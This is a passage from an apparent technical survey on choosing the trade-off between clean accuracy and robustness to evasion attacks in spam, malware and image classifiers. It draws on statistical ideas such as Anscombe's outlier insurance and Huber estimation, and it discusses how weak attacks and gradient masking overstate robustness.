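Their spam experiment used the same public email collection as Biggio and colleagues, a vocabulary of 500 words and a linear SVM. In each of five runs, they trained on 2,500 emails and tested on another 2,500. They set λ to 0.5, the highest of three values that kept the loss in detection of unaltered spam within 1%. They then compared the selected features with those that forward selection picks on accuracy alone. Without an attack, the two methods did not differ significantly. Under attack, selection with the robustness term did significantly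 better for all the vocabulary sizes they reported, from 100 to 400 words. This held whether the spammer knew the filter or had only an imitation of it trained on 500 emails. But a spammer who knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 of them.

This is a cleaner test of the A + λS rule than the Drebin experiment, because the two methods differ only in the term λS. They use the same classifier, training algorithm and search procedure.

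The second experiment gave weaker evidence. It used an SVM with a curved boundary to detect malware in PDF files from 114 keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing an object tends to corrupt the file. Backward elimination with λ = 0.9 produced classifiers that were harder to evade on average, with no significant loss of clean accuracy. But the results varied a lot across the ten runs, each trained on only 500 files. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier. When the attacker had only an imitation of it, the method did significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 features once the attacker could add more than about three keywords.

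The method mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot reduce the counts of these keywords, and so has trouble making a malicious file look legitimate. If attackers found a way to remove keywords, this choice of features would lose much of its advantage.

Since simulating attacks is slow, a designer may want a measure of robustness that needs no attack. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, use the evenness of the weights,

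$$E=\frac{\sum_j|w_j|}{d\,\max_j|w_j|}$$

where d is the number of features. E is 1 when all weights are equal in size and 1/d when only one of them differs from zero. They cross-validate SVMs by a sum of clean performance, 0.1 or 0.2 times E, and 0.1 times the share of weights that are exactly zero, because zero weights save memory and processing time on small devices.

The shortcut is unreliable. On the PDF data, one of their classifiers had less even weights than the standard SVM but resisted attacks better. E doesn't account for limits on which changes an attacker can make, and this attacker could only add keywords. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on different samples of emails and found almost no correlation between a similar measure of evenness and the number of changes needed for evasion. They suggest that the measure fails because it is calculated from the weights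 alone, without the data. For example, if a word has a large positive weight but hardly any spam contains it, most spammers can't delete it to evade the filter. Capping weights during training can still help, as it did with Drebin, but evenness seems a poor way to rank the finished classifiers.

### Tuning adversarial training

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) studied two settings of adversarial training for neural networks: the perturbation radius of the training attacks and the share of training images replaced with attacked versions. They used MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and tested every network against attacks of a fixed radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN). After ordinary training, the networks correctly classified 99.8% of clean MNIST images and 99.3% of clean SVHN images,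 but only 17.6% and 0.4% of attacked ones.

The team then trained networks with 50 combinations of the two settings on each data set, ten times per combination. Raising either setting tended to lower clean accuracy and raise accuracy under attack. Past a certain point, accuracy under attack also fell sharply, probably because the networks were too small to learn from such strong attacks. On SVHN, accuracy under attack had several separate peaks, at different settings from those that worked best on MNIST. A designer who raises the settings too far can therefore end up with a network that is less accurate both on clean data and under attack.

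Duesterwald and colleagues searched for the settings with the highest accuracy under attack, once freely and once with a limit on the clean accuracy that the network may lose. A grid search over 50 combinations found these:

| Data set and limit | Attacked share of training images | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no limit | 0.86 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
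| MNIST, at most 1.6 points lost | 0.49 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN, no limit | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN, at most 14 points lost | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the limit saved 14.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.7 points under attack. Under the A + λS rule, the designer would prefer the unlimited setting only if λ exceeded 14.7/1.7, or about 8.6. A network can still exceed the limit on test images. The MNIST network lost 1.8 points on them, slightly more than the limit, perhaps because the team tuned on a separate validation set. Under very tight limits, random search sometimes found no acceptable setting.

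Once someone has fixed the attack that defines S, validation can set the training radius like any other hyperparameter. The best training radius differed from the radius of the test attack, and for MNIST it was 0.49 or 0.22 against attacks of 0.3. Validation can set K, the number of deletions that a spam filter trains against, and the caps on Drebin's weights in the same way. The forecast about the attacker is now part of S instead of the training method. In this experiment, that forecast is the test radius, which the team took from Mądry and colleagues for MNIST.

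A much larger study asked how much the ordinary hyperparameters matter in this kind of tuning. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, trained three networks, one each on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, in 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors. To compare search methods, they minimised a weighted average of two error rates,

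$$w\,(1-A)+(1-w)\,(1-S),\qquad w=0.5$$

with S as accuracy under attack. Dividing by w shows that this is the same as maximising A + λS with λ = (1 − w)/w. Equal weights therefore mean λ = 1, a hundred times the value in the Drebin experiment.

Mendes and colleagues trained their networks in two phases, first normally and then adversarially. Using separate learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes for the two phases raised the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. On average, the best configuration with separate settings had a 9% lower clean error and a 5% lower error under attack than the best with shared settings. These reductions are relative, so error rates of 20% would fall to 18.2% and 19%. The paper also reports reductions of up to 80% and 43%, but those are the largest gains over particular first-phase settings, which were often poor. The adversarial phase generally benefited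 from lower learning rates, probably because a network that has already learned the task needs only small corrections.

To save time, they tested many candidates with a weaker, faster form of adversarial training. The standard version refined each attack in 20 steps. Networks trained with 5 or 10 steps ranked in much the same order as those trained with 20, with correlations above 80% in every case. With a single step, the correlation was above 95% on ImageNet but as low as 53% elsewhere. A search method that mixed fast and slow trials reached equally good results up to 2.1 times as fast as the same method without the weaker attacks. This makes A + λS more practical for neural networks, as long as the final comparison uses the strong attack.

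### More than one attacker

S depends on which attack the designer simulates, and different attacks can call for opposite settings. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, consider two attackers who cannot see inside the network. One builds attacks on substitute networks and hopes that they also work on the target. The other sends the target up to 500 altered versions of an image and learns from its answers. For a single network on CIFAR-10 with no adversarial training, the learning rate alone had these effects:

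| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under substitute-based attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Their explanation is that a low learning rate makes the network's output vary more abruptly as the image changes. This makes the network less similar to the attacker's substitute models, which are usually smooth, but it also helps an attacker who can test many small changes find a damaging one sooner. Few people would think of the learning rate as a robustness parameter, and a designer who simulated only one of these attackers would choose a poor learning rate for defending against the other.

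Zimmer and Karame define S as the lower of the two accuracies under attack. They run a genetic search over 100 configurations instead of fixing λ in advance, and keep the Pareto front, the configurations that no other configuration beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. They then choose the configuration with the highest S among those on the front that lose at most 5 points of clean accuracy. For the single network, this gave 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the substitute-based attack and 30% under the query attack, compared with averages of 92%, 8% and 28% over all the settings they had tried individually. Adversarial training scored 18 and 38 points higher under the two attacks, with one point less clean accuracy, but it can take up to 40 hours of processor time per model.

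For any positive λ, the configuration with the highest A + λS lies on the Pareto front, but some points on the front don't have the highest score for any λ. Suppose a designer can choose "none" (97% clean accuracy, 30% under attack), a filter (94% and 50%) or "strong" (92% and 85%). The filter beats "none" only if λ is above 0.15, and beats "strong" only if λ is below about 0.06, so no λ selects it. But a designer who wanted the most robust model that loses at most 3 points of clean accuracy would choose the filter. A limit on lost accuracy can therefore select a model that the weighted sum would not select for any λ.

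Other recent work mostly leaves the choice of λ for later or takes it from earlier work. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares robust training methods and keeps two networks from each search, the one with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest accuracy under attack. These correspond to λ = 0 and a very large λ, and the paper leaves the values in between to the reader.

Many training methods also have their own trade-off weight. This weight affects training, while λ is applied to the measured results, so the two numbers are not comparable. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), raising such a weight improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. The paper settles on 8/9 as a good balance for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and notes that SVHN can take a higher value with little loss. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum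 of Threat Levels* (2026) instead varies how often clean images appear in training. On CIFAR-10, a larger share of clean images raised a small network's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its accuracy under attacks of 8/255 from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, it raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 46.6%. A weight that suits one network may therefore need retuning for another.

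Researchers do not always retune the trade-off weight. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes a new form of adversarial training, compares it with two established methods and leaves their trade-off weights at 6, the value in the original papers. This keeps the comparison consistent with earlier work. But a designer who uses 6 in a working system also adopts a balance between clean accuracy and robustness that other people chose for a benchmark.

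## What the weight on robustness means and how to set it

A weight of 0.1 or 0.5 is hard to judge by itself. It becomes easier to judge when A and S share a scale, because λ then follows from the attack probability p. Dividing a filter's accuracy in use, (1 − p)A + pS, by 1 − p does not change which filter comes out best, and it leaves

$$A+\frac{p}{1-p}\,S,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{p}{1-p}\quad\text{and}\quad p=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

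The weight λ is the odds of an attack, or the number of attacked emails for each unattacked one. In the running example, "medium" overtakes "none" at λ = 1/40 = 0.025, because it loses one point of clean accuracy and gains 40 points under attack. "Strong" overtakes "medium" at λ = 4/15, or about 0.267. These weights correspond to attack probabilities of about 2.4% and 21%, the same switching points as before.

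| λ | Implied attack probability | Points under attack that offset one clean point | Choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 9% | 10 | Medium |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 | Strong |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | Strong |

The last row corresponds to the tuning study by Mendes and colleagues, who gave the two error rates equal weight. Equal weights are convenient for comparing search methods, but a designer who used them would be preparing for attacks on half of all images.

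The formula treats all mistakes as equally costly. If a mistake on an attacked email does c times as much harm as one on an ordinary email, the weight becomes

$$\lambda=c\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A λ of 0.01 can therefore mean that 1% of cases arrive under attack and all mistakes are equally harmful, or that 0.1% do and mistakes on those cases are ten times as harmful as others. The designer needs to say which, because p is a forecast of how often attacks will happen, while c is a judgment about how much worse the resulting mistakes are.

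The value of λ also depends on which emails S covers. Suppose that half of all mail is spam and spammers disguise a tenth of their messages, so 5% of all mail is attacked. In the running example, S is accuracy on attacked emails only, so p is 5% and λ is 0.053. The cross-validation procedure in the previous section instead scores the filter on a whole fold, with all the spam disguised and the legitimate mail unchanged. For that S, p is the disguised share of the spam, 10%, and λ is 0.111.

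### A weight of 0.01 in malware detection

For the Drebin malware detector, Demontis and colleagues set λ to 0.01. Their A and S are both detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, so this λ corresponds to a probability of about 1%. Only malware is attacked, so this is a share of malicious apps rather than of all apps.

Their S weights every attack budget up to the largest equally, so the rule in effect spreads this 1% evenly over those budgets. A designer who expects most attackers to make only a few changes could give the small budgets more weight. The simulated attacker also knows all of the detector's weights, which Demontis and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. If the 1% is meant as the share of malware from attackers who know that much, it may be too high.

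They chose 0.01 to protect clean detection, however, rather than by forecasting attacks, and a small λ does limit the loss. Let f₀ be the candidate with the highest clean score and f the one that the rule selects. Since f has the higher total,

$$A(f_0)-A(f)\;\le\;\lambda\,\big[S(f)-S(f_0)\big]\;\le\;\lambda$$

because S lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.01, the rule gives up at most one percentage point of clean detection, as estimated by cross-validation, and it would give up the full point only for a gain of 100 points under attack.

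Such a small weight can still change the choice when clean scores nearly tie. If two settings detect 95.0% and 94.8% of unaltered malware, but 30% and 70% under attack, the more robust setting has the higher total, 95.5 against 95.3. But differences this small are hard to measure. Each training set in the Drebin experiment held about 1,300 malicious apps, so a detection rate near 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The difference between two settings tested on the same apps is less noisy than that, but a gap of a few tenths of a point could still be partly due to chance.

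### When the weight is not a probability

In the feature selection method of Zhang and colleagues, S is the average number of words a spammer has to change. Without rescaling, λ would be measured in accuracy per word, so a value of 0.01 would mean the designer is willing to lose one percentage point of accuracy to make spammers change one more word. If S counted letters instead of words, the designer would need a different λ even for the same spammers. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 for spam and 0.9 for PDF malware. The odds formula would turn these values into attack probabilities of 33% and 47%, but those probabilities are meaningless here.

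Dividing S by its largest value, as they do, removes its unit but lets a losing candidate affect the choice between the others. This happens in an invented example with λ = 0.2 and scores in percentage points.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Words to change | Score if only X and Y compete | Score if Z competes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 96% | 8 | 112 | **100** |
| Y | 94% | 10 | **114** | 99 |
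| Z | 70% | 40 | – | 90 |

Adding filter Z changes the winner from Y to X, even though Z is too inaccurate to win. Z raises the largest value of S from 10 to 40, so Y's advantage of two words counts a quarter as much. When S is an accuracy and λ comes from a forecast, adding a losing candidate cannot affect the choice between the others.

To turn a count of changes into a probability of detection, the designer has to forecast how many words spammers will change. The designer also needs to know how the number of changes required to evade the filter varies across emails, not just its average. One filter might require 10 changes for every spam email, while another requires 2 for half of them and 18 for the rest. Both average 10, but a spammer who changes up to 5 words per email gets nothing past the first filter and half of all spam past the second.

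Even when scores share a scale, the derivation needs a measure that averages over cases, as accuracy and the detection rate do. F1 does not, so the F1 of mixed data is generally not the weighted average of the F1 scores of its parts.

The attack probability p may also depend on the filter. If p is 20% for both filters, "medium" classifies 90.8% of emails correctly and "strong" 90.6%. But if "strong" discouraged spammers enough to reduce p to 5%, while p stayed at 20% for "medium", the accuracy of "strong" would rise to 91.7% and it would be the better choice. No single λ can represent both attack rates, so the designer would have to forecast how spammers will react to each filter and compare the expected accuracies directly.

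### Settings that no weight selects

As the previous section showed, a designer who limits lost accuracy may choose a setting that they would not choose with any λ. Suppose the running example had another such setting, with 93% clean accuracy and 72% accuracy under attack. A designer who requires at least 93% clean accuracy would choose it over "medium" because it is two points more accurate under attack.

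Whether the weighted sum is at fault depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants the highest expected accuracy, the new setting is a poor option, because "medium" or "strong" does better whatever the value of p. The designer could also send each email at random to "medium" with a probability of 30% and to "strong" otherwise. This mixture has a clean accuracy of 93.2% and an accuracy under attack of at least 80.5%, which beats the new setting on both measures. The 80.5% figure applies when a spammer gets one attempt per email. A spammer who can send many versions of the same message gets a new random draw each time.

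The floor makes more sense when falling below it has consequences that an average does not capture, for example if the firm has promised its customers 93% accuracy on ordinary mail. The firm may also need a filter that always treats the same email the same way, which rules out the mixture. The weighted sum cannot represent such requirements, because a large enough gain in S can make up for any loss in A.

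### A cap on lost accuracy

The same kind of requirement can replace λ altogether. If κ is the largest loss of clean accuracy that the designer accepts, the rule is

$$\max_h\;S(f_h)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad A(f_h)\ge A_{\max}-\kappa$$

where A_max is the highest clean accuracy among the candidates. Among the three original settings, the rule selects "none" if κ is below 1 point, "medium" from 1 point to just under 5, and "strong" from 5 points upward.

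Zhang and colleagues came close to this rule when they chose λ. They explain that too small a weight lets performance under attack drop quickly, while too large a weight selects features that work badly even on unaltered spam, which also lowers detection under attack. Their main decision was to limit lost detection to 1%, and λ = 0.5 followed from that limit. But they tried only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so some value in between may have offered more protection within the same limit.

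A cap is easier to reuse across problems than a weight. A one-point cap means the same loss of detection whether S counts words, keywords or correct answers, whereas λ needs a new value each time the scale of S changes. The cap also applies to performance on data like the archive, which cross-validation can estimate. Setting it does not require a forecast of p, although every choice still suggests one. Somebody who gives up a point of clean accuracy for "medium" is acting as though p were between 2.4% and 21%, if they care about expected accuracy.

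Ties aside, any setting that some λ selects can also be selected by a cap on lost accuracy. If f has the highest A + λS, any more robust candidate must be less accurate on clean mail, because otherwise its total would be higher. Setting the cap to the accuracy lost with f therefore selects f. But a cap can also select a setting that no λ selects, such as the one with 93% and 72%.

The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how much robustness is gained for the lost accuracy. For example, if a filter has 96.9% clean accuracy and 69.5% accuracy under attack, a one-point cap still selects "medium", which lowers clean accuracy by another 0.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by only half a point. That change improves expected accuracy only if the filter is under attack for more than 64% of emails. Plotting S against A for all the candidates would show the problem immediately.

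A one-point loss of accuracy can also be larger than it sounds. Moving from "none" to "medium" raises the error rate on clean mail from 3% to 4%, which is a third more mistakes. For a filter that is 99.5% accurate, losing a point would triple the errors. A designer could instead state the cap as a proportion of the existing errors, particularly when clean accuracy is already high.

Both security studies also limit the false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases wrongly flagged, to 1% when they measure detection. For a firm that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that limit allows 100 to be blocked, and a higher detection rate under attack may not justify that many complaints. The designer has to set this limit as well, because neither λ nor the cap on lost detection covers it.

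### Premiums and protection

Statisticians faced a similar choice earlier, when deciding whether to discard outliers. A chemist who measures the same quantity four times may get one reading far from the others. Discarding it protects the average against a gross error, such as a misread instrument, but a rule that discards distant readings will sometimes discard good ones. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared such a rule to a householder's fire insurance. The householder should ask what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives, and how great the danger of fire is.

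Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when all the readings are good, and the protection as the reduction in mean squared error when some readings are bad. Earlier writers had instead treated rejection as a kind of significance test and fixed the rate at which a rule should discard good readings, from about one in 1,000 to one in 2n, where n is the number of readings in the set. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained these rates.

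For n readings from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, his simplest rule works as follows:

1. Compute the average of all the readings.
2. Find the reading farthest from it.
3. If the distance is more than rσ, discard that reading and average the rest. Otherwise keep them all.

The limit r determines the premium, which is approximately

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\Big[2t\,\varphi(t)+2\Phi(-t)\Big],\qquad t=r\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

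where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. The bracket is the contribution of values beyond ±t to the variance of a standard normal distribution. For four readings, a premium of 2% corresponds to a limit of about 2.8. If σ is 1 and the readings are 49, 50, 51 and 55, the average is 51.25 and the last reading lies 3.75 from it. The rule discards that reading and returns 50.

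Anscombe thought the acceptable premium should depend on how much one fears bad readings, but that few people would care about the exact figure as long as it was small. He worked out rules for premiums of 2% and 1%. For comparison, he noted that rounding readings to intervals of half a standard deviation also increases the variance by about 2%, a loss statisticians commonly accepted just to simplify their calculations.

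The exact premium mattered little in his calculations. In a large sample, lowering it from 2% to 1% raises the limit from 3.14 to 3.37 standard deviations. By a criterion he set, the size of error the rule protects well against rises only from 5.1 to 5.4 standard deviations. When the protection changes so little with the premium, people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule.

But a low premium does not guarantee useful protection. With three readings and an unknown σ, a 2% premium leads to a rule that discards an extreme reading only if it lies more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme does. A bad reading would have to be off by about 79 standard deviations for the rule to discard it half the time. Anscombe called this rule "utterly useless and absurd". A designer who caps the loss of clean accuracy should also check how well the chosen model performs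 under attack, because even the most robust model within the cap may still be easy to fool.

The comparison with insurance has limits for security, because a spammer may well look for the filter's weak points, whereas fires happen regardless of how a house is insured. In the running example, "Strong" also lowers clean accuracy by five points. That loss is too large to accept without considering the danger, and whether it is reasonable depends heavily on p.

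### Efficiency as a cap

In 1964, Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, studied estimators that reduce the influence of distant readings without discarding them. The estimate T minimises the sum of ρ(x_i − T) over all the readings x_i, where

$$\rho(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12t^2&\text{if }|t|<k\\[2pt] k|t|-\tfrac12k^2&\text{if }|t|\ge k\end{cases}$$

with distances in standard deviations. Small deviations count by their square, as they do for the mean, and large ones in proportion to their size, as they do for the median. The mean corresponds to an infinite k, and the median is the limit as k approaches 0.

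Huber set k by an assumption about the data. A known share α of the readings comes from some unknown symmetric distribution and the rest from a normal one, and k minimises the largest variance that any such contamination can cause in large samples. He also found the distribution for which this largest variance occurs. Its density is (1 − α)e^(−ρ(t))/√(2π), and since a density must integrate to 1,

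$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}=2\Phi(k)-1+\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}$$

Software usually sets k instead by limiting the accuracy lost on good data. *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase* (Koller and Mächler, 2024), the documentation of a statistics package, gives k = 1.345 for 95% efficiency. Efficiency here is the variance of the best estimator for normal data divided by the variance of the one in use, so 95% efficiency means that the variance is 1/0.95 − 1, or 5.3%, higher than the best. The documentation also gives constants for the same efficiency in several other methods, such as 4.685 for the bisquare. Efficiency can be compared across methods even though the constants can't be compared directly, just as a cap on lost accuracy can be compared across problems with different λ.

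Putting k = 1.345 into the equation gives α ≈ 5.8%. An analyst who accepts 95% efficiency therefore gets the estimator that Huber would recommend to someone who expects about 6% of the readings to be bad. With that much contamination, the mean's variance has no upper limit, but the estimator's variance in large samples is at most 1.29 times what the mean would have on clean data, whatever symmetric distribution the bad readings follow.

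That forecast is sensible for many data sets. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, writes that a model with 1% to 10% gross errors typically describes real data better than a purely normal model does. He shows the effect of ignoring such errors by comparing two measures of spread. The root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient than the mean absolute deviation if the errors are exactly normal. But if between 0.2% and 50% of the readings come from a normal distribution three times as wide, the mean absolute deviation is better. Like the filter with no protection, the root-mean-square deviation is the best choice only if disturbances are very rare.

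A statistician knows from long experience roughly how common measurement errors are. A designer who faces a new kind of attacker has no comparable record, so a limit that works well in statistics may be a poor choice for a spam filter. The limit may also become a habit. In another statistics program, most weight functions have default settings based on 95% efficiency, according to its manual, SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*. Users can accept these defaults without asking whether a 5.3% premium suits their data, which is close to what Anscombe objected to in the old rejection rates.

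### Using a forecast without relying on it fully

*The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise between trusting a guessed probability distribution and preparing for the worst case. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected loss that any procedure can achieve. The analyst keeps only procedures whose worst-case expected loss exceeds this minimum by no more than a chosen amount, then picks the one with the lowest average loss under the guessed distribution.

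In the running example, the worst case is an attack on every email, in which "none", "medium" and "strong" have error rates of 70%, 30% and 15%. If the designer allows up to 15 points more than the minimum of 15%, "medium" and "strong" remain. With a guess of p = 1%, "medium" is right on 95.7% of emails and "strong" on 91.9%, so the designer chooses "medium". "None" would have reached 96.3%, but the limit excludes it because its error rate could rise to 70% if the guess were wrong.

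Hodges and Lehmann's method limits the worst-case error and then maximises performance under the forecast, whereas a cap on lost clean accuracy limits the accuracy lost if no attack comes and then maximises robustness. Their method suits a designer who has some idea of p but does not fully trust it. The designer must choose a forecast, an allowance and a definition of the worst case. For example, if the designer believed that attackers could never reach more than 10% of the mail, the worst-case error rates would be 9.7%, 6.6% and 8.7%, and "none" would remain eligible with an allowance of only 3.1 points.

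### The objection that every rule needs a judgement

The designer cannot use the archive to choose λ, p or κ, just as they could not use it to choose the number of words to protect against. A sceptic could therefore say that the procedure only replaces one arbitrary choice with others. A designer can also try several values and report the one that favours a preferred model, which would make the procedure look more principled than it is.

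The numbers are still easier to dispute than the settings they replace. Few people could say whether the weights in a malware detector should stay below 0.5, but someone who follows malware can have an opinion on whether attackers will tailor 1% of it to evade the detector. The people who handle complaints about blocked mail can say whether another false alarm in every hundred messages is acceptable. Writing down p and κ before seeing the results makes it harder to adjust them afterwards. Labelled cases collected after deployment can show whether the forecast of p was reasonable.

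The designer often does not need a precise figure. If one colleague expects attacks on 5% of emails and another expects 15%, both should choose "medium", so they don't need to resolve the difference. A disagreement between 1% and 5% does affect the choice, so further evidence would be useful, such as other firms' experience with similar filters.

Stating the numbers can also expose judgements that do not fit together. If a designer forecasts p = 1% but is willing to give up a full point of clean accuracy for "medium", expected accuracy alone does not justify the choice, because "medium" breaks even at p = 2.4%. The forecast and the choice are consistent if a mistake on an attacked email does at least about 2.5 times as much harm as one on an ordinary email. The designer can then ask whether that is true of the firm's mail.

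## How the robustness term is estimated and how it can mislead

A designer who has chosen λ still has to estimate S, which can take almost any value for the same filter. In the 2014 spam experiment, every filter's detection rate fell to zero once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words per email, so S could be high or zero depending on how many changes were allowed. The designer has to decide which attacker to simulate, and the simulation has to find the changes that attacker would find.

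### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal determines which mistakes count. If spammers want their messages to get through, S can be a detection rate. But a detection rate doesn't measure the damage if an attacker wants to make the filter useless by getting it to block legitimate mail. With more than two classes, S also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label. Getting a classifier to label a cat as a dog is harder than getting it to give the cat any wrong label, so S is higher if only "dog" counts as a success for the attacker.

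The worst case is an attacker who knows every weight in the model. An attacker who knows less can attack a substitute model or query the real one. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing. Someone who attacks a malware detector must have some idea of the features it uses, or their changes to the malware may have no effect.

Capability covers which data the attacker can change, by how much and under what constraints, such as the need to keep malware working.

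### One budget, an average or a whole curve

The simplest S is accuracy under attack at one fixed budget. Another approach is to find, for each case x, the size r(x) of the smallest change that makes the classifier get it wrong, with r(x) = 0 if it is wrong already. Accuracy under attacks of any size ε then follows:

$$S(\varepsilon)=\text{share of cases with } r(x)>\varepsilon$$

Plotting S(ε) against ε gives a robustness curve. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) computes the whole curve from one run of an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. This took about 5 seconds in their test, compared with about 20 for a fixed-budget attack repeated at several budgets. On nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist changes of 8/255, changes of 11/255 to 13/255 were enough to fool each model on half of the images, which a test at 8/255 alone would not have shown.

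The average smallest change equals the area under the curve:

$$\operatorname{average}\,r(x)=\int_0^\infty S(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

For a count of words, the integral becomes the sum S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + … Zhang and colleagues used the average number of words in feature selection, and Demontis and colleagues used the average detection rate for Drebin. Both averages therefore summarize the same kind of curve, but the detection rate only covers budgets up to a maximum, M.

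Any such summary can hide an important difference. In the earlier example, a spammer has to change 10 words in every email to evade the "even" filter, but 2 words in half of the emails and 18 in the rest to evade the "uneven" one.

| Spammer's budget | Detection, even filter | Detection, uneven filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 100% | 50% |
| 15 words | 0% | 50% |
| Average over 1 to 10 words | 90% | 55% |
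| Average over 1 to 20 words | 45% | 45% |

The even filter has a large lead when M is 10 but only ties when M is 20. The full curves would show the designer that it is better against spammers who change 2 to 9 words and worse against those who change 10 to 17.

A robustness curve gives more information than a single score, but a selection rule needs one number. *AttackBench* (2024) criticises earlier comparisons of robustness curves for relying on visual inspection of the plots. Visual inspection is enough if one curve lies above another at every budget. When curves cross, the designer has to specify how likely each budget is and weight the detection rates accordingly. Some benchmarks have a weighting built in. For example, MultiRobustBench, which *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* uses to compare training methods, combines results at several attack strengths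 into one score.

### Weak attacks and masked gradients

For a linear filter, the designer can calculate the most harmful changes exactly. This is rarely possible for neural networks or curved boundaries, so the simulated attacker has to search, usually by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the loss fastest. If the search fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the algorithm missed it. The measured S is therefore an upper limit on the true S, apart from sampling error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call such scores potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction", since a defender would want a guaranteed minimum.

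Biggio and Roli describe an early case from 2013, in which two researchers attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, an SVM with a curved boundary. Their strongest attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, and they suspected that the curved boundary made the detector hard to evade. But their attack was better suited to linear classifiers, and later attacks that followed the gradient of the curved boundary evaded detectors of this kind.

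A model can also make the gradient useless without becoming more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push the pixel to the next level and alter the label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports the same problem in two other kinds of defence. Some add randomness, which makes the gradient different each time. Others use very long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

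Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. By approximating those gradients or averaging over the defences' randomness, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the attack budgets the defences' designers had set. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood the attacks, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

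Masking often leaves signs. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- An attack without access to the model's weights does better than one with access.
- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient search finds nothing.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An unlimited budget still does not fool the model every time.

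The checklist for detecting gradient obfuscation came with a warning that it may not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still began treating it as a sufficient test, and argue that it cannot be conclusive.

### How selection rewards a failed simulation

A weak attack does more harm when the designer uses S to choose between models. Let e be the amount by which the simulation overstates a candidate's robustness. The designer then maximises

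$$A+\lambda\,(S+e)=(A+\lambda S)+\lambda e$$

Among candidates of similar quality, the rule favours the one whose robustness the simulation overstates most. More test data will not reduce e, because e is not sampling error. Each additional candidate increases the chance that at least one has a large e.

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that has its own trade-off weight. Both networks used the same settings but different random seeds, and both were trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They then compared a ten-step gradient attack with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four.

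| Network | Clean accuracy | Under the ten-step attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

When S is measured with the ten-step attack, the unstable network wins for every λ because it scores higher on both measures. The regular network wins at λ above about 0.23 if S is measured with AutoAttack instead. One of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients, and it alone cut the unstable network's accuracy to 12.2%, which suggests gradient masking.

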